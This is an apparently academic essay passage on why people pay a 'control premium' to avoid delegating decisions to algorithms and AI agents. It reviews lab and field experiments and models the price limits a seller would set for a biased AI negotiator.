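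In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied the right to override an algorithm in a market game with 300 participants. Pairs of participants acted as rival firms and set prices each round. The firm with the lower price sold to all 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4 points each. Participants played five matches of many rounds. Some could hand all their pricing to an algorithm at the start of a match. Others could adopt the same algorithm as an adviser and override its price in any round. The algorithm started at a price of 4, which maximized the two firms' combined earnings, and briefly cut its price if the rival undercut it.

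On average, 53 percent of participants adopted the algorithm when they had to let it set every price, and the rate was 29 percentage points higher when they could override it. This difference doesn't measure a control premium, because the right to override had instrumental value. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 points in a round, but a firm that drops to 3 alone earns 180. Undercutting the algorithm isn't profitable in the long run, since it retaliates, but a human rival might not retaliate. Participants who saw the recommendations also learned what a rival's algorithm was likely to do.

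Full delegation became less common with experience, falling by about five percentage points per match. This may have been a reasonable response to results, since by the last match the average market price was 3.12 among participants who had no algorithm and about 0.4 lower among those who could delegate fully. The algorithm kept prices high when both firms used it, but both did so in only about a quarter of these markets after the first match.

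### Human and AI agents compared

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, come closer to separating distrust from a taste for control. In two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting, the same participants stated how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, but were more willing to delegate to the AI.

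Participants did not delegate less to the AI than to the human, so distrust of machines was probably not the main obstacle to delegation. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people generally prefer to make their own decisions. Their results would also fit a preference for control that is weaker when no other person takes over. Overconfidence would also reduce delegation to both agents, because a participant may accept that an agent does better than most people and still consider herself an exception.

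An earlier experiment, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024), varied how much participants gained or lost by ceding control to an algorithm. Information about the algorithm's accuracy made them more willing to cede control when this cost more than keeping it, but they still used the algorithm too little. Some of the original reluctance must therefore have come from not knowing how good the algorithm was. The remaining reluctance could be a control premium, but it could also be overconfidence, or distrust that the information didn't dispel.

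Other research suggests that people trade control against benefits when deciding whether to accept a machine. In three experiments with 841 participants, Schaap and co-authors (2025) had people compare human and algorithmic agents that offered different benefits and gave them different amounts of say in decisions about money or romance. The researchers found little evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Both benefits and having a say affected which agents people accepted, and their relative importance depended on the context.

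*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, from booking travel to giving emotional support. Many respondents were happy for the AI to do much of the work as long as they kept some involvement or the final say. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent and expected to save money, and less when they worried that it would make the activity less fulfilling, a concern that resembles self-reliance. Trust and fulfilment each predicted the answers after controlling for the other, so one person may well have both reasons for refusing. However, the questions were hypothetical, and respondents paid nothing to ask for the final say.

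### Delegating lottery choices

Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a co-author let people delegate choices between lotteries to an algorithm, much as an investor might use a robo-adviser. One algorithm always picked the lottery with the highest expected value, and most people delegated to it from the start. Noticeably fewer delegated to another algorithm, which used a person's earlier choices to predict what she would pick, while avoiding clearly bad options.

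These results are evidence against a large control premium that everyone has and that applies to every agent. Participants who delegated to the expected-value algorithm did so before seeing how delegation would turn out. Many of them were probably also risk-averse, which the algorithm didn't take into account. If nearly everyone placed a high value on choosing, most participants should have refused to delegate.

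Many people could still have a small control premium. Suppose a cautious person faces a choice between $8 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $12, which is worth $9.60 on average. She would take the $8. The expected-value algorithm would take the gamble, which raises her expected earnings by $1.60. If she cares about that gain and can tolerate the risk, she may delegate despite a control premium of 50 cents. An algorithm that had correctly learned her preferences would also take the $8. Delegating to it would save her a little effort but earn her nothing extra, so even a premium of 50 cents could be enough to make her refuse.

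The lower delegation rate for the preference-inferring algorithm therefore doesn't prove distrust, but participants' reactions to bad luck do suggest some. They mostly stuck with their decision to delegate or not. After a round that paid nothing, however, they were more likely to abandon the algorithm that inferred their preferences, and only that one. An unlucky draw gives people who want control for its own sake no more reason to want it, whereas people who weren't sure that the algorithm understood them might take the loss as evidence that it didn't. Still, the researchers could rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main reason for the difference in delegation.

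Doubts about an algorithm of this kind may also be justified. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose a lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, predicted 74 percent of their choices in 13 new pairs when given their earlier choices, and 71 percent when given only their instructions. It would have chosen differently from its principal about a quarter of the time. Not all of these differences were errors, since people don't always make the same choice twice, but people had some reason to fear that the agent would get their preferences wrong.

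When participants had to delegate either to an agent that had their past choices or to one that had their instructions, they picked the more accurate agent no more often than chance. They couldn't keep the decision themselves, so most of these bad choices must have come from mistaken beliefs rather than a taste for control. People with equally poor beliefs about an agent and about themselves could easily under-delegate without any control premium.

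### Letting a utility switch off the air conditioning

Some electric utilities pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners or water heaters when the grid is short of power. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) reports that participation averaged only 9.4 percent across 32 such programs. Korting designed an experiment to test whether a taste for control is part of the reason.

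Suppose an hour of cooling on a hot afternoon is worth $3 to a household. Under one contract, the utility shuts off the air conditioner on one day in ten. Under another, it raises the price to $3.35 an hour on those days, and the household decides not to pay. The household goes without cooling on those days either way, so if it cares only about outcomes, it should value the two contracts equally. Any extra amount it would pay for the second contract is a control premium.

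Korting tested this with 180 Cornell students, using time on a word-search puzzle in place of cooling. Students earned $1 per word and found an average of 3.6 words in 30 seconds and 7.3 in a minute. They were willing to pay an average of $2.66 for the extra 30 seconds. Each student then considered a lottery with an 80 percent chance that she could buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20 percent chance that she couldn't buy it. She stated the highest fixed price she would prefer to this lottery.

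A student who values the extra time at $2.66 and cares only about average earnings should state about $1.53 (0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66). Students typically stated more than their own valuations implied. After allowing for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, Korting put the average premium at 29 cents, or 17.2 percent. Overconfidence can't easily explain this premium, because a student who overrates her skill at word searches will also overstate the value of the extra time, and the calculation uses her own valuation.

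The premium rose to 53 cents when the chance of losing the option doubled to 40 percent, and to 59 cents when the stakes doubled instead. Across these lotteries, 76 percent of students had a positive average premium. The 17.2 percent and Bartling and colleagues' 16.7 percent are percentages of different quantities, so their closeness means little.

Part of the premium may not be about control. Students also paid 8 percent too much to avoid lotteries that raised the price of extra time to a level they would still pay. Korting subtracts this to get a lower bound of 9 percent. When the higher price was clearly more than a student would pay, she still had the choice but no reason to use it. Students were willing to pay about as much to avoid this as to avoid losing the choice altogether, which is a harder problem for the control explanation. Korting suggests that a prohibitive price may itself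 feel like a loss of control, but students may also have simply overvalued the chance of getting more time. When Korting asked about a price only two cents too high, 70 percent said they would prefer it to having no option, but that question was hypothetical.

In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) worked with a large Canadian utility to randomly assign households to different offers. Two of the offers included the same remote-controlled devices for heaters, hot-water tanks and car chargers, and the same rewards for using less electricity during three-hour peak periods. Under one, the utility turned the devices down automatically, though the household could cancel this with a button in an app. Under the other, the household had to turn them down itself.

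Of the households invited, 42 percent accepted the devices when the utility would control them, and 48 percent accepted when they would control the devices themselves. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, only about one in eight households that would have taken the devices turned them down because the utility would be operating them. Some of those households may have distrusted the utility rather than valued control. The right to cancel probably made utility control easier to accept. All the households had also already downloaded the utility's app, so other customers might be more reluctant.

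Households that kept control made little use of it. They cut their consumption by 4.8 percent during peak periods, about the same as households with no devices, while households under utility control cut theirs by 26.3 percent. By cutting so little, they missed out on rewards but kept their heating and hot water on. The rewards were only a few dollars each time and may not have been worth the trouble or the discomfort, so we can't conclude that these households under-delegated.

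### How much of the premium carries over

A random draw took the option away from Korting's students, so they had no agent to resent. The principals in Ferreira and colleagues' study likewise demanded a premium when only a bot would take over. These results, together with the low use of AI agents in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments, make it likely that some people would pay to keep control from a machine.

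The size of the premium is much less certain. *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control* (Estache, Foucart and Georgalos, 2025) gives one reason to expect a smaller premium with machines. Participants solved tasks and then chose whose answer would determine their pay. As usual, they preferred their own answer to a partner's, but this preference disappeared when the alternative was a lottery that was equally likely to pick either answer. In Korting's experiment, the premium was roughly proportional to the chance of losing control, so about half of it should have remained here. Its disappearance suggests that people object to a particular person taking over, as they also seemed to in the experiment where Freundt and colleagues replaced a person with a coin. But a lottery that picks the participant's own answer half the time isn't much like an AI agent that makes the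 whole decision.

The type of decision probably matters at least as much as the type of agent. For a quick choice between lotteries, many people might pay almost no premium to keep control from a machine, given how readily they delegated to the expected-value algorithm. For a project they have planned themselves, the premium could be about as large as with a human agent. Bartling and colleagues' 17 percent could therefore apply to some decisions, but we shouldn't assume it applies to machines in general.

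None of these experiments measured what people would pay to keep a decision from a machine they correctly believed was better at it. Ferreira and colleagues' bots had no such advantage. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's agents did perform better, but some participants may not have believed the agents would outperform them personally. The laboratory algorithms also had no vendor whose motives people might reasonably suspect.

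## What a control premium predicts about an AI negotiator's discretion

An AI negotiator makes, answers or accepts offers on a person's behalf. To forecast how much freedom people will give one, we have to combine control premiums from other decisions with a simple model of the sale. These forecasts are inferences, not published findings.

A control premium's predictions about an AI negotiator's discretion depend on what the seller dislikes about delegating. A seller who minds no longer being the one who decides will tend to refuse agents outright, while one who minds each bit of freedom the agent gets will use an agent but set tight limits.

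### A premium on holding the decision at all

Suppose a man selling a desk would get $100 on average by bargaining himself, and an AI negotiator would get him $112. If he values making the decisions himself at 16.7 percent of the payoff, the average in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, the agent must get him about $117 before he will use it. He would therefore forgo $12 by bargaining himself, and improving the agent until it got him $115 wouldn't change his mind.

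The $117 is a rough guess. Measured in expected payoffs, the premium was only 7.1 percent, so the agent would need to earn about $107, and the seller would use it. He would also use it if his premium were the 5 percent that Freundt and colleagues found for choices between lotteries. But in the shape experiment of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, where the agents were algorithms, the premium for gains was £2.50 on an expected £5, even after correcting for overconfidence. At that rate the agent would have to earn $150. Bargaining isn't much like any of these tasks, and an average is a poor guide to any one seller, since some people would pay to avoid deciding.

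A large control premium doesn't always lead to a large loss. When playing for gains, participants in the shape experiment earned only £0.71 less per choice than they could have, because half of the algorithms weren't worth using and participants used many of the rest.

### The best price limits

So far, the woman selling her bike has either let the agent decide the price or decided it herself. She could also let the agent decide within limits she sets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees traded their belongings through agents based on its model Claude. They told the agents in advance what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then struck 186 deals without consulting them again. Afterwards, 46 percent said they would pay for such an agent, though these were volunteers who work on AI. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to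 one he already owned, so price instructions don't cover everything a principal cares about.

This example finds the best limits for the bike when the agent has a bias of b = 0.2, which means it always aims $240 above the best price. The best price is equally likely to be anywhere from $800 to $2,000, or from 0 to 1 on the model's scale. We assume for now that the seller has no taste for control. She has no use for a floor because the agent never asks for less than $1,040. A ceiling can help her by holding the price down when the agent would otherwise ask too much.

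Call the ceiling c. The agent hits it whenever the best price, θ, is above c − b. If θ is below c, the ceiling still lets the agent ask too much, and raising it makes the error worse. If θ is above c, the ceiling keeps the price too low, and raising it helps. For each θ, a small increase in the ceiling reduces her loss at a rate of 2(θ − c). Adding this up over all the cases in which the agent hits the ceiling gives the benefit of raising it:

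∫ 2(θ − c) dθ, from c − b to 1, = (1 − c)² − b².

She should keep raising the ceiling until this benefit falls to zero, at c = 1 − b. With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8, or $1,760. The agent then hits the ceiling when the best price is between $1,520 and $2,000, and $1,760 is the midpoint of that range.

With probability 1 − 2b, the agent prices below the ceiling and overshoots by b, so her loss is b². In the remaining cases, the error is uniformly distributed between b too high and b too low, which adds 2b³/3 to her expected loss. Her total expected loss is b² − 4b³/3 = 0.0293, or $35.20, compared with $48 if the agent has no ceiling and $100 if she sets the price without the agent.

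*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies the same problem with an AI agent whose bias the principal may not know. It proves that no menu of permitted actions does better than a single ceiling, unless the possible biases are very large. The result assumes that the principal knows how likely each price is to be the best one.

With a fixed premium, she loses all of κ as soon as the agent sets any price. The ceiling stays at $1,760, because moving it doesn't recover any of the premium. She delegates if 0.0293 + κ is less than 0.0833, so she refuses once κ is above about 0.054, or $64.80. The seller with a premium of $60 refused an agent with no limits, but she would accept one with this ceiling, since $35.20 plus $60 is less than $100. A seller with a premium of $70 would still refuse, and would earn $64.80 less on average than if she had delegated.

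It is unclear how to convert a laboratory percentage into such a premium. Five percent of a $1,400 sale is $70, enough to make her refuse. But the bike is worth at least $800 in any case, and 5 percent of the remaining $600 is only $30. No experiment shows whether people who bargain think of the full $1,400 or only the $600.

### A premium on each unit of discretion

Now suppose that the seller's loss from delegating is proportional to the width of the price range she allows. She still loses κ if she allows the whole range, but only half of κ if she allows half of it. With κ at 0.02, her loss from allowing the whole range is $24, or 2 cents for every dollar between the lowest and highest permitted price.

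She now raises the ceiling only as long as the benefit is greater than κ. She stops when (1 − c)² − b² = κ, which gives

c = 1 − √(b² + κ).

She also has a reason to set a floor. If she sets it at f, above b, the agent must ask even more than it wants to when the best price is very low. Raising the floor increases her expected loss at a rate of f² − b², but she gains κ for each unit of discretion it removes. She therefore raises it until the two rates are equal, at f = √(b² + κ).

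With b = 0.2 and κ = 0.02, the square root, s, is about 0.245, and the permitted range narrows from 0.2–0.8 to 0.245–0.755. The expected loss is 2s³/3 + b²(1 − 2s). The table also includes a seller whose premium is five times as large.

| Seller's choice | Permitted prices | Expected loss | Expected loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best limits with no taste for control | $1,040–$1,760 | 0.0293 | $35.20 |
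| Limits with κ = 0.02 per unit | $1,094–$1,706 | 0.0302 | $36.24 |
| Limits with κ = 0.10 per unit | $1,249–$1,551 | 0.0450 | $53.99 |
| Setting the price without the agent | None | 0.0833 | $100.00 |

Cutting $54 off each end of the range costs the seller about a dollar, while cutting $27 off each end would cost only about 25 cents. Small departures from the best limits cost little because, near those limits, tightening them prevents almost as much loss as it causes.

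Even a seller with κ at 0.10 ends up $46 better off using the agent than refusing it. If the same κ were a fixed premium, she would refuse. The money she loses to a taste for control may therefore depend less on how strong that taste is than on whether she can satisfy it by tightening the agent's limits.

Tight limits don't prove that she has such a taste. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the best ceiling is 1 − √(b̄² + σ²), where b̄ is the agent's average bias and σ² is the variance of its possible biases. This is the same formula with σ² in place of κ. A seller who cares only about money would also choose a ceiling of $1,706 if she thought the agent equally likely to overshoot by $70 or by $410, and she would lose no money by choosing it.

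The floor could help tell the two sellers apart. If the agent is sure to price too high and only the amount is uncertain, a seller who cares only about money has no reason to set a floor, because it could only push the price further above the best price. A seller with a taste for control would set one anyway. This test fails if the seller fears that the agent will sell too cheaply, as the Muse user said his agent did.

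Caution can also look like a taste for control. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who has no idea how likely each state of the world is and wants to guard against the worst case. Her best rule is randomized, with a default action and a gap in what the agent may choose, rather than a simple range. If she knows only the largest bias the agent could have, she should restrict the agent as though it had that bias.

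### Refusing an agent or restricting it

Consumer surveys suggest that many people would reject an AI agent even if it had to stay within tight limits. If they objected mainly to each added unit of discretion, most should accept such an agent. According to Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of respondents were uncomfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase and pay for it, even with preset spending limits and rules. In a Visa survey covered in Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*, six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without their approval.

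A fixed premium could explain these answers, but so could distrust. Forrester's respondents worried about errors, liability and data security as well as losing control, and a spending limit only partly addresses those worries. The wording of the question also matters. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports that 69 percent of more than 2,000 US consumers would let AI buy something without their approving the individual transaction. People were most trusting about routine purchases, and some may have had only those in mind when they answered. None of these surveys asked about bargaining, and the respondents had no money at stake.

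An experiment could distinguish the two kinds of premium by letting people set the limits for an agent whose accuracy they know, with real earnings at stake. If the premium is fixed, people would either allow the profitable range or refuse to use the agent. If it applies to each unit, many would choose ranges that are somewhat too narrow.

### Managers who keep decisions from their staff

The closest theory is Dessein and Holden's model of firms whose managers enjoy making decisions. The premium in their model is fixed, because a manager either delegates a decision completely or keeps it. Dessein and Holden cite evidence from outside the laboratory that attitudes to hierarchy correlate strongly across countries with how much firms delegate to plant managers, though this could have many causes.

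Unlike the bike seller, a manager has a boss who can take the decision away from her. Suppose a purchasing manager decides whether an AI agent may negotiate with suppliers. She knows the right terms 20 percent of the time, and otherwise her guess costs the firm $100. Deciding for herself is worth $40 to her. The AI can always identify the right terms, but its bias also costs the firm money.

If the bias costs $50, she delegates whenever she doesn't know the terms, and the firm loses $40 on average. If it costs $70, she never delegates, because $70 plus her $40 control premium is more than the $100 loss from deciding uninformed. The firm then loses $80 on average and would do better to bypass her and let the AI negotiate every time. If the bias costs $90, she still never delegates, but the firm is better off leaving the decision with her. The firm may therefore have reason to give a somewhat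 worse agent more authority, because the manager would otherwise never use it.

Dessein and Holden also find that top managers tend to keep too many decisions. Their example is a university president who must fill a post in economics. If she leaves it to the dean of the business school, he may not know the best candidate either and may pass the decision to the head of economics, who cares mainly about his own division. The president has less to gain from delegating than the dean does, so a weaker taste for control is enough to stop her from delegating. A seller may be in a similar position if her AI assistant can pass the bargaining to another company's agent.

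In their model, a manager who also designs the organization never removes herself. The bike seller is in this position, so any solution must be one she accepts.

### Predictions for experiments

If people value control for its own sake, they should prefer to keep final approval rather than delegate fully, even when their approval makes the outcome worse. In the bike example, a seller who takes the agent's advice but sets the price herself loses $73 on average, compared with $35.20 if the agent decides under the best ceiling. She would therefore keep the final say if she placed a fixed premium of more than $37.80 on having it.

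Surveys offer only loose support. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 322 US consumers, respondents were more open to AI that helps them research products than to AI that decides what to buy, but only 31 percent would let it even narrow down their choice of household supplies. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they would want an AI to do a task, only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or have the last word, although some people may have taken that right for granted.

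Requiring approval also protects people from an agent's mistakes, so those who want it don't necessarily value control for its own sake. A better test would use an agent whose proposals are known to be better than the principal's revisions, as in the bargaining game of *Choose Your Agent*, where the AI outperformed human traders.

Refusals should also persist when more money is at stake. The bike seller with a fixed premium of $70 turns down an agent that would save her $64.80. In a sale with ten times as much at stake, the agent would save her $648, and she would delegate if her premium stayed at $70. But Bartling and colleagues found that premiums rose roughly in proportion when they doubled the stakes. If hers rose proportionally, to $700, she would still refuse. If she instead places a premium on each unit of discretion, her limits should stay equally tight relative to the range of possible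 prices.

Better alignment should lead more people to delegate, but it should not remove the premium. A perfectly informed agent with no bias needs no limits, yet a seller with κ at 0.02 per unit would still restrict it to prices between $970 and $1,830. That takes $170 off each end of the range, compared with $54 for the agent that overshoots by $240. An unnecessary restriction should therefore be easiest to detect with a well-aligned agent, even if κ stays the same. The difference would be larger if κ rises with alignment, as it seemed to in the laboratory.

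Accurate information about an agent's performance should change what people believe about it, but not how much they value control. The two sellers both set a ceiling of $1,706, one because she wasn't sure of the agent's bias and the other because she likes control. If a long record shows that the agent always overshoots by $240, the unsure seller should raise her ceiling to $1,760. The other seller already knew the agent's bias, so she should keep her ceiling at $1,706.

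People may still distrust an AI somewhat after seeing good evidence of its performance. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate, but revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. Suppose a seller expects an agent without limits to cost her $130, and its record justifies an estimate of $48. If she revises her estimate only halfway, she will still expect the agent to cost her $89, and a control premium of just over $11 is enough to make her refuse. A researcher who assumed she had accepted the $48 estimate would conclude that control was worth more than $52 to her. To avoid this mistake, experimenters need to show people the agent's record and then ask them again what they expect of it.

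## Experiments on handing negotiations to AI

The bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* provides evidence on whether people will give up money to keep the final say over an AI negotiator. Players could decide on every turn whether to bargain themselves or use an AI. More than twice as many wanted an AI that advised them as wanted one that acted for them, yet groups earned the most in games where the AI could act alone. Players seem to have given up earnings to keep control, but other explanations are possible.

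### Three kinds of help in a trading game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has her own private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of any other colour. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one at random to make the trade. Each player makes three offers and earns the increase in the total value of her chips over the game.

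Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another. If the player who values blue less sells five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and the buyer gains $2. They would gain twice as much by trading ten, but neither knows what blue is worth to the other.

In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people in 81 groups played three such games online. Each group had a different kind of AI help in each game, in random order. Players could use or ignore the help on every turn, and they couldn't see whether others were using it. All three kinds ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers picked for its speed.

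| Mode | What the AI does | Players who would choose it again | Proposals made with the AI | Change in group gains compared with human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Recommends a move, which the player can submit, change or ignore | 44.0% | 54.9% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Comments on a move that the player has drafted | 15.2% | 43.4% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Makes the move, which the player can't change or veto | 19.3% | 48.5% | +0.084 |

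The remaining 21.4 percent of players said they would rather have no AI at all.

The last column measures a group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained if everyone's values had been public and nobody had ended up worse off. The human baseline comes from an earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which 216 people played without AI. Its reported average was 0.537, so access to the Delegate raised a group's share of the possible gains from about 54 to 62 percent. Taken alone, that difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.033). But testing three modes makes it more likely that at least one will look good by chance, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.10.

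The baseline is also weak. The researchers describe pay in the two experiments as identical, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4 plus the gains from one of two games, whereas the later players received $10 plus their average gain from three. Qian and colleagues also found that people captured 59 percent of the possible gains when the game had three colours of chip, so the baseline depends on which versions of the game it includes. The researchers tested each mode against this baseline, not against the other modes. Comparing the modes would have been more reliable because the same groups played all three.

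Another comparison also suggests that 0.084 is too high. Three copies of the AI playing one another captured 59.5 percent of the possible gains, while groups with access to the Delegate captured about 62 percent, even though they used it for only half of their proposals. People and the AI may have complemented each other, but chance or an unsuitable baseline could also explain the difference.

### Whether people filtered out good proposals

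The researchers think the AI made good proposals in every mode. They attribute the Delegate's advantage to the lack of a "human filter", meaning that only its proposals reached the other players unchanged. People playing without AI tend to offer even swaps, such as three chips for three. The AI proposed larger trades, averaging 12 or 13 chips instead of about ten, and its accepted trades were worth more to the two traders together.

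Players bypassed the AI for 45 percent of their proposals in Advisor games, 57 percent in Coach games and 52 percent in Delegate games. Those who asked the Advisor for a proposal changed it 29 percent of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5 percent of Coach users changed their own offer after reading the AI's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96 percent of the time.

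These habits may have cost players money, but they explain little of the difference between the Advisor and the Delegate. The table shows how many trades went through and how much the two traders gained on average from each trade.

| Accepted trades | Advisor games | Delegate games |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed with the AI | 158 trades, $3.20 each | 160 trades, $3.29 each |
| Proposed without the AI | 157 trades, $2.68 each | 186 trades, $3.11 each |

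The trades in the first row are nearly the same for the Advisor and the Delegate, though they should differ most if editing had spoiled the Advisor's proposals. This may be because players left most recommendations alone and shrank the ones they changed by only about half a chip on average. Multiplying out the figures shows that nearly nine-tenths of the Delegate's lead came from trades that people proposed without the AI. Players bypassed the Delegate slightly more often than the Advisor, so more frequent bypassing of the Advisor can't explain the lead either.

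The researchers suggest that the Delegate's good offers improved trading for everyone. But Advisor games had just as many good AI-assisted trades, without the same benefit. The researchers acknowledge that skilled bargainers may have been especially likely to play for themselves when the alternative was the Delegate. Time pressure could also have contributed. A turn lasted 60 seconds and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, after which Advisor and Coach users still had to read its message and make their move.

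### Reasons for wanting the last word

Players' behaviour is weaker evidence of a control premium than their stated preferences. When asked which mode they would use again, 44 percent of players chose the Advisor and 19 percent the Delegate, but players had used the Advisor for 55 percent of their proposals and the Delegate for 49 percent. If most players had valued control highly, they should have used the Delegate much less.

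The delays may have reduced use of the Advisor more than use of the Delegate, so the gap in actual use might have been wider without them. A player who uses the Delegate for one turn gives up much less control than someone who lets an agent sell a bike, because the player can take over again on the next turn.

Few people wanted the Coach, even though it left them with the final say just as the Advisor did, so a taste for control can't explain its unpopularity. Convenience evidently mattered too, since drafting a move, waiting for the Coach's comments and redrafting took 35 to 40 seconds of a 60-second turn.

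Players also had a financial reason to prefer the Advisor. In the bike example, the seller loses money by keeping the final say because the agent distorts its advice. But the Advisor and the Delegate used the same instructions for making proposals, apart from the description of their roles. A player who submitted every recommendation unchanged should have earned about as much as with the Delegate, though it would have taken some time and effort. If she thought she could occasionally improve on a recommendation, the Advisor was the better choice even if she cared only about money. She would lose money only if she misjudged which recommendations to change.

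She had little basis for judging that, because the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played. People who trusted AI more before the game used it more, but the correlation was modest (about 0.25). Players used the AI for only 26 to 29 percent of their decisions to accept or decline an offer, which require little more than working out what the offer is worth. They sought help mainly with making offers, which is harder, as we would expect if people use an assistant where they need it.

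It is unclear whether players who refused the Delegate lost money by doing so. The average individual's share of the possible gains was 0.207 with access to it and 0.179 without, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067, or 0.20 after correction), and it includes any benefit from other players' use of the AI. In Delegate games, people who made all their own proposals captured 0.218, while those who used the AI captured 0.201. The people who refused may have been better bargainers, but the figures also fit the possibility that delegating benefits the group while each player does best to let the others do it.

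An AI can also raise the group's gains by giving too much away. Qian and colleagues found that earlier models playing the same game often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss to themselves. The agent in *Choose Your Agent* was told to propose only profitable trades, but the paper reports the two traders' combined gains and not each trader's share. A principal needs to know her own share to tell whether refusing the AI was a mistake.

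The researchers consider algorithm aversion the simplest explanation, but a control premium remains possible because the wish to adjust an algorithm's output may itself reflect a taste for control. Overconfidence seems less likely, at least for the players who wanted no AI. Before the game, they were less confident in their ability than the others (3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 to 4.25). They also found playing less mentally demanding, so they may have felt less need for help.

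### How others treat a player seen as AI

A principal may also keep control because other people would treat her agent worse than they treat her. *Choose Your Agent* ruled out this possibility by hiding who was using the AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied it directly by labelling some players as AI.

The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds together. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but people made every move, and no player knew their own label.

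In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled Human. Worse terms accounted for about 71 percent of the gap. Players labelled AI were also left out more often, joining 83.5 percent of final agreements compared with 88.2 percent for players labelled Human. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave an average of 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. The earnings gap did not shrink noticeably over the ten rounds.

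Some groups had read that AI players acted independently, and others that a person might have delegated decisions to the AI. There was no clear evidence that people were kinder to the AI when a person stood to lose from its failure, though we might expect them to be. The gap was 16.0 pence when the AI was supposedly independent and 14.8 pence when it was supposedly a delegate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.848). The researchers couldn't quite rule out a meaningful benefit, since their test of whether the two gaps were practically equal narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

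Other experiments are more consistent with such a benefit. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to forgo money when a person received the algorithm's earnings. Godazgar and colleagues cite that experiment, along with Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, as evidence that people may respond more favourably to an AI when they understand that a person benefits. In both experiments, some participants faced an actual algorithm. People may respond less to a vague statement that somebody might have delegated than to knowing that a particular person will get the money.

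Even so, the possible penalty is large enough to affect whether delegating pays. Against two opponents labelled Human, being labelled AI cost a player an estimated 14.7 pence per round, about 18 percent of the 80.5 pence that people earned on average in all-Human groups. To offset this, an AI negotiator would have to bargain about 22 percent better than its principal. In *Choose Your Agent*, access to the Delegate raised a player's share by only about 16 percent. An 18 percent penalty would reduce that share from 0.207 to 0.170, slightly below the 0.179 that people captured without AI.

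This calculation combines two different games, so it only illustrates how a penalty could cancel out the agent's advantage. People have more room to shortchange an opponent when dividing a fixed number of points than when trading chips, because a chip trade normally has to benefit both sides. A real AI might also bargain differently from the people who were labeled as AI. Still, a seller who expects buyers to make lower offers to her agent has an instrumental reason to negotiate herself, and if she is right, she isn't under-delegating.

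### An experiment that would put a price on control

*Choose Your Agent* did not measure how much people would pay for control. To measure this, an experiment would have to fix other players' behaviour, show participants how good the agent is and attach money to the choice. The chip game could be adapted to do this.

Each participant would first play several games against computer opponents, which would respond the same way to her offers and the agent's. She would then see how much she and the agent had each gained from the same starting chips. Before the next game, the researchers would ask how much she expected to gain by playing herself and how much by delegating. Her answers would show any remaining overconfidence or distrust.

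She would then make a series of choices between playing and delegating, with a fee for delegating in some and a bonus in others. One choice, picked at random, would count. Suppose she expects to gain $4 by playing and $5 by delegating. If only money matters to her, she should delegate as long as the fee is below $1. If she delegates only when the bonus is at least 50 cents, control appears to be worth $1.50 to her. Some people would have a negative premium, like the player in *Choose Your Agent* who wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision."

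Differences in effort and risk could also distort this figure. Playing takes effort, so participants who delegate should have to enter the agent's moves by hand, which would at least take up their time. Playing and delegating may also carry different risks. To correct for this, the researchers could later ask each participant to price two lotteries that have the same possible payoffs as playing and delegating but involve no bargaining, as Bartling and colleagues did.

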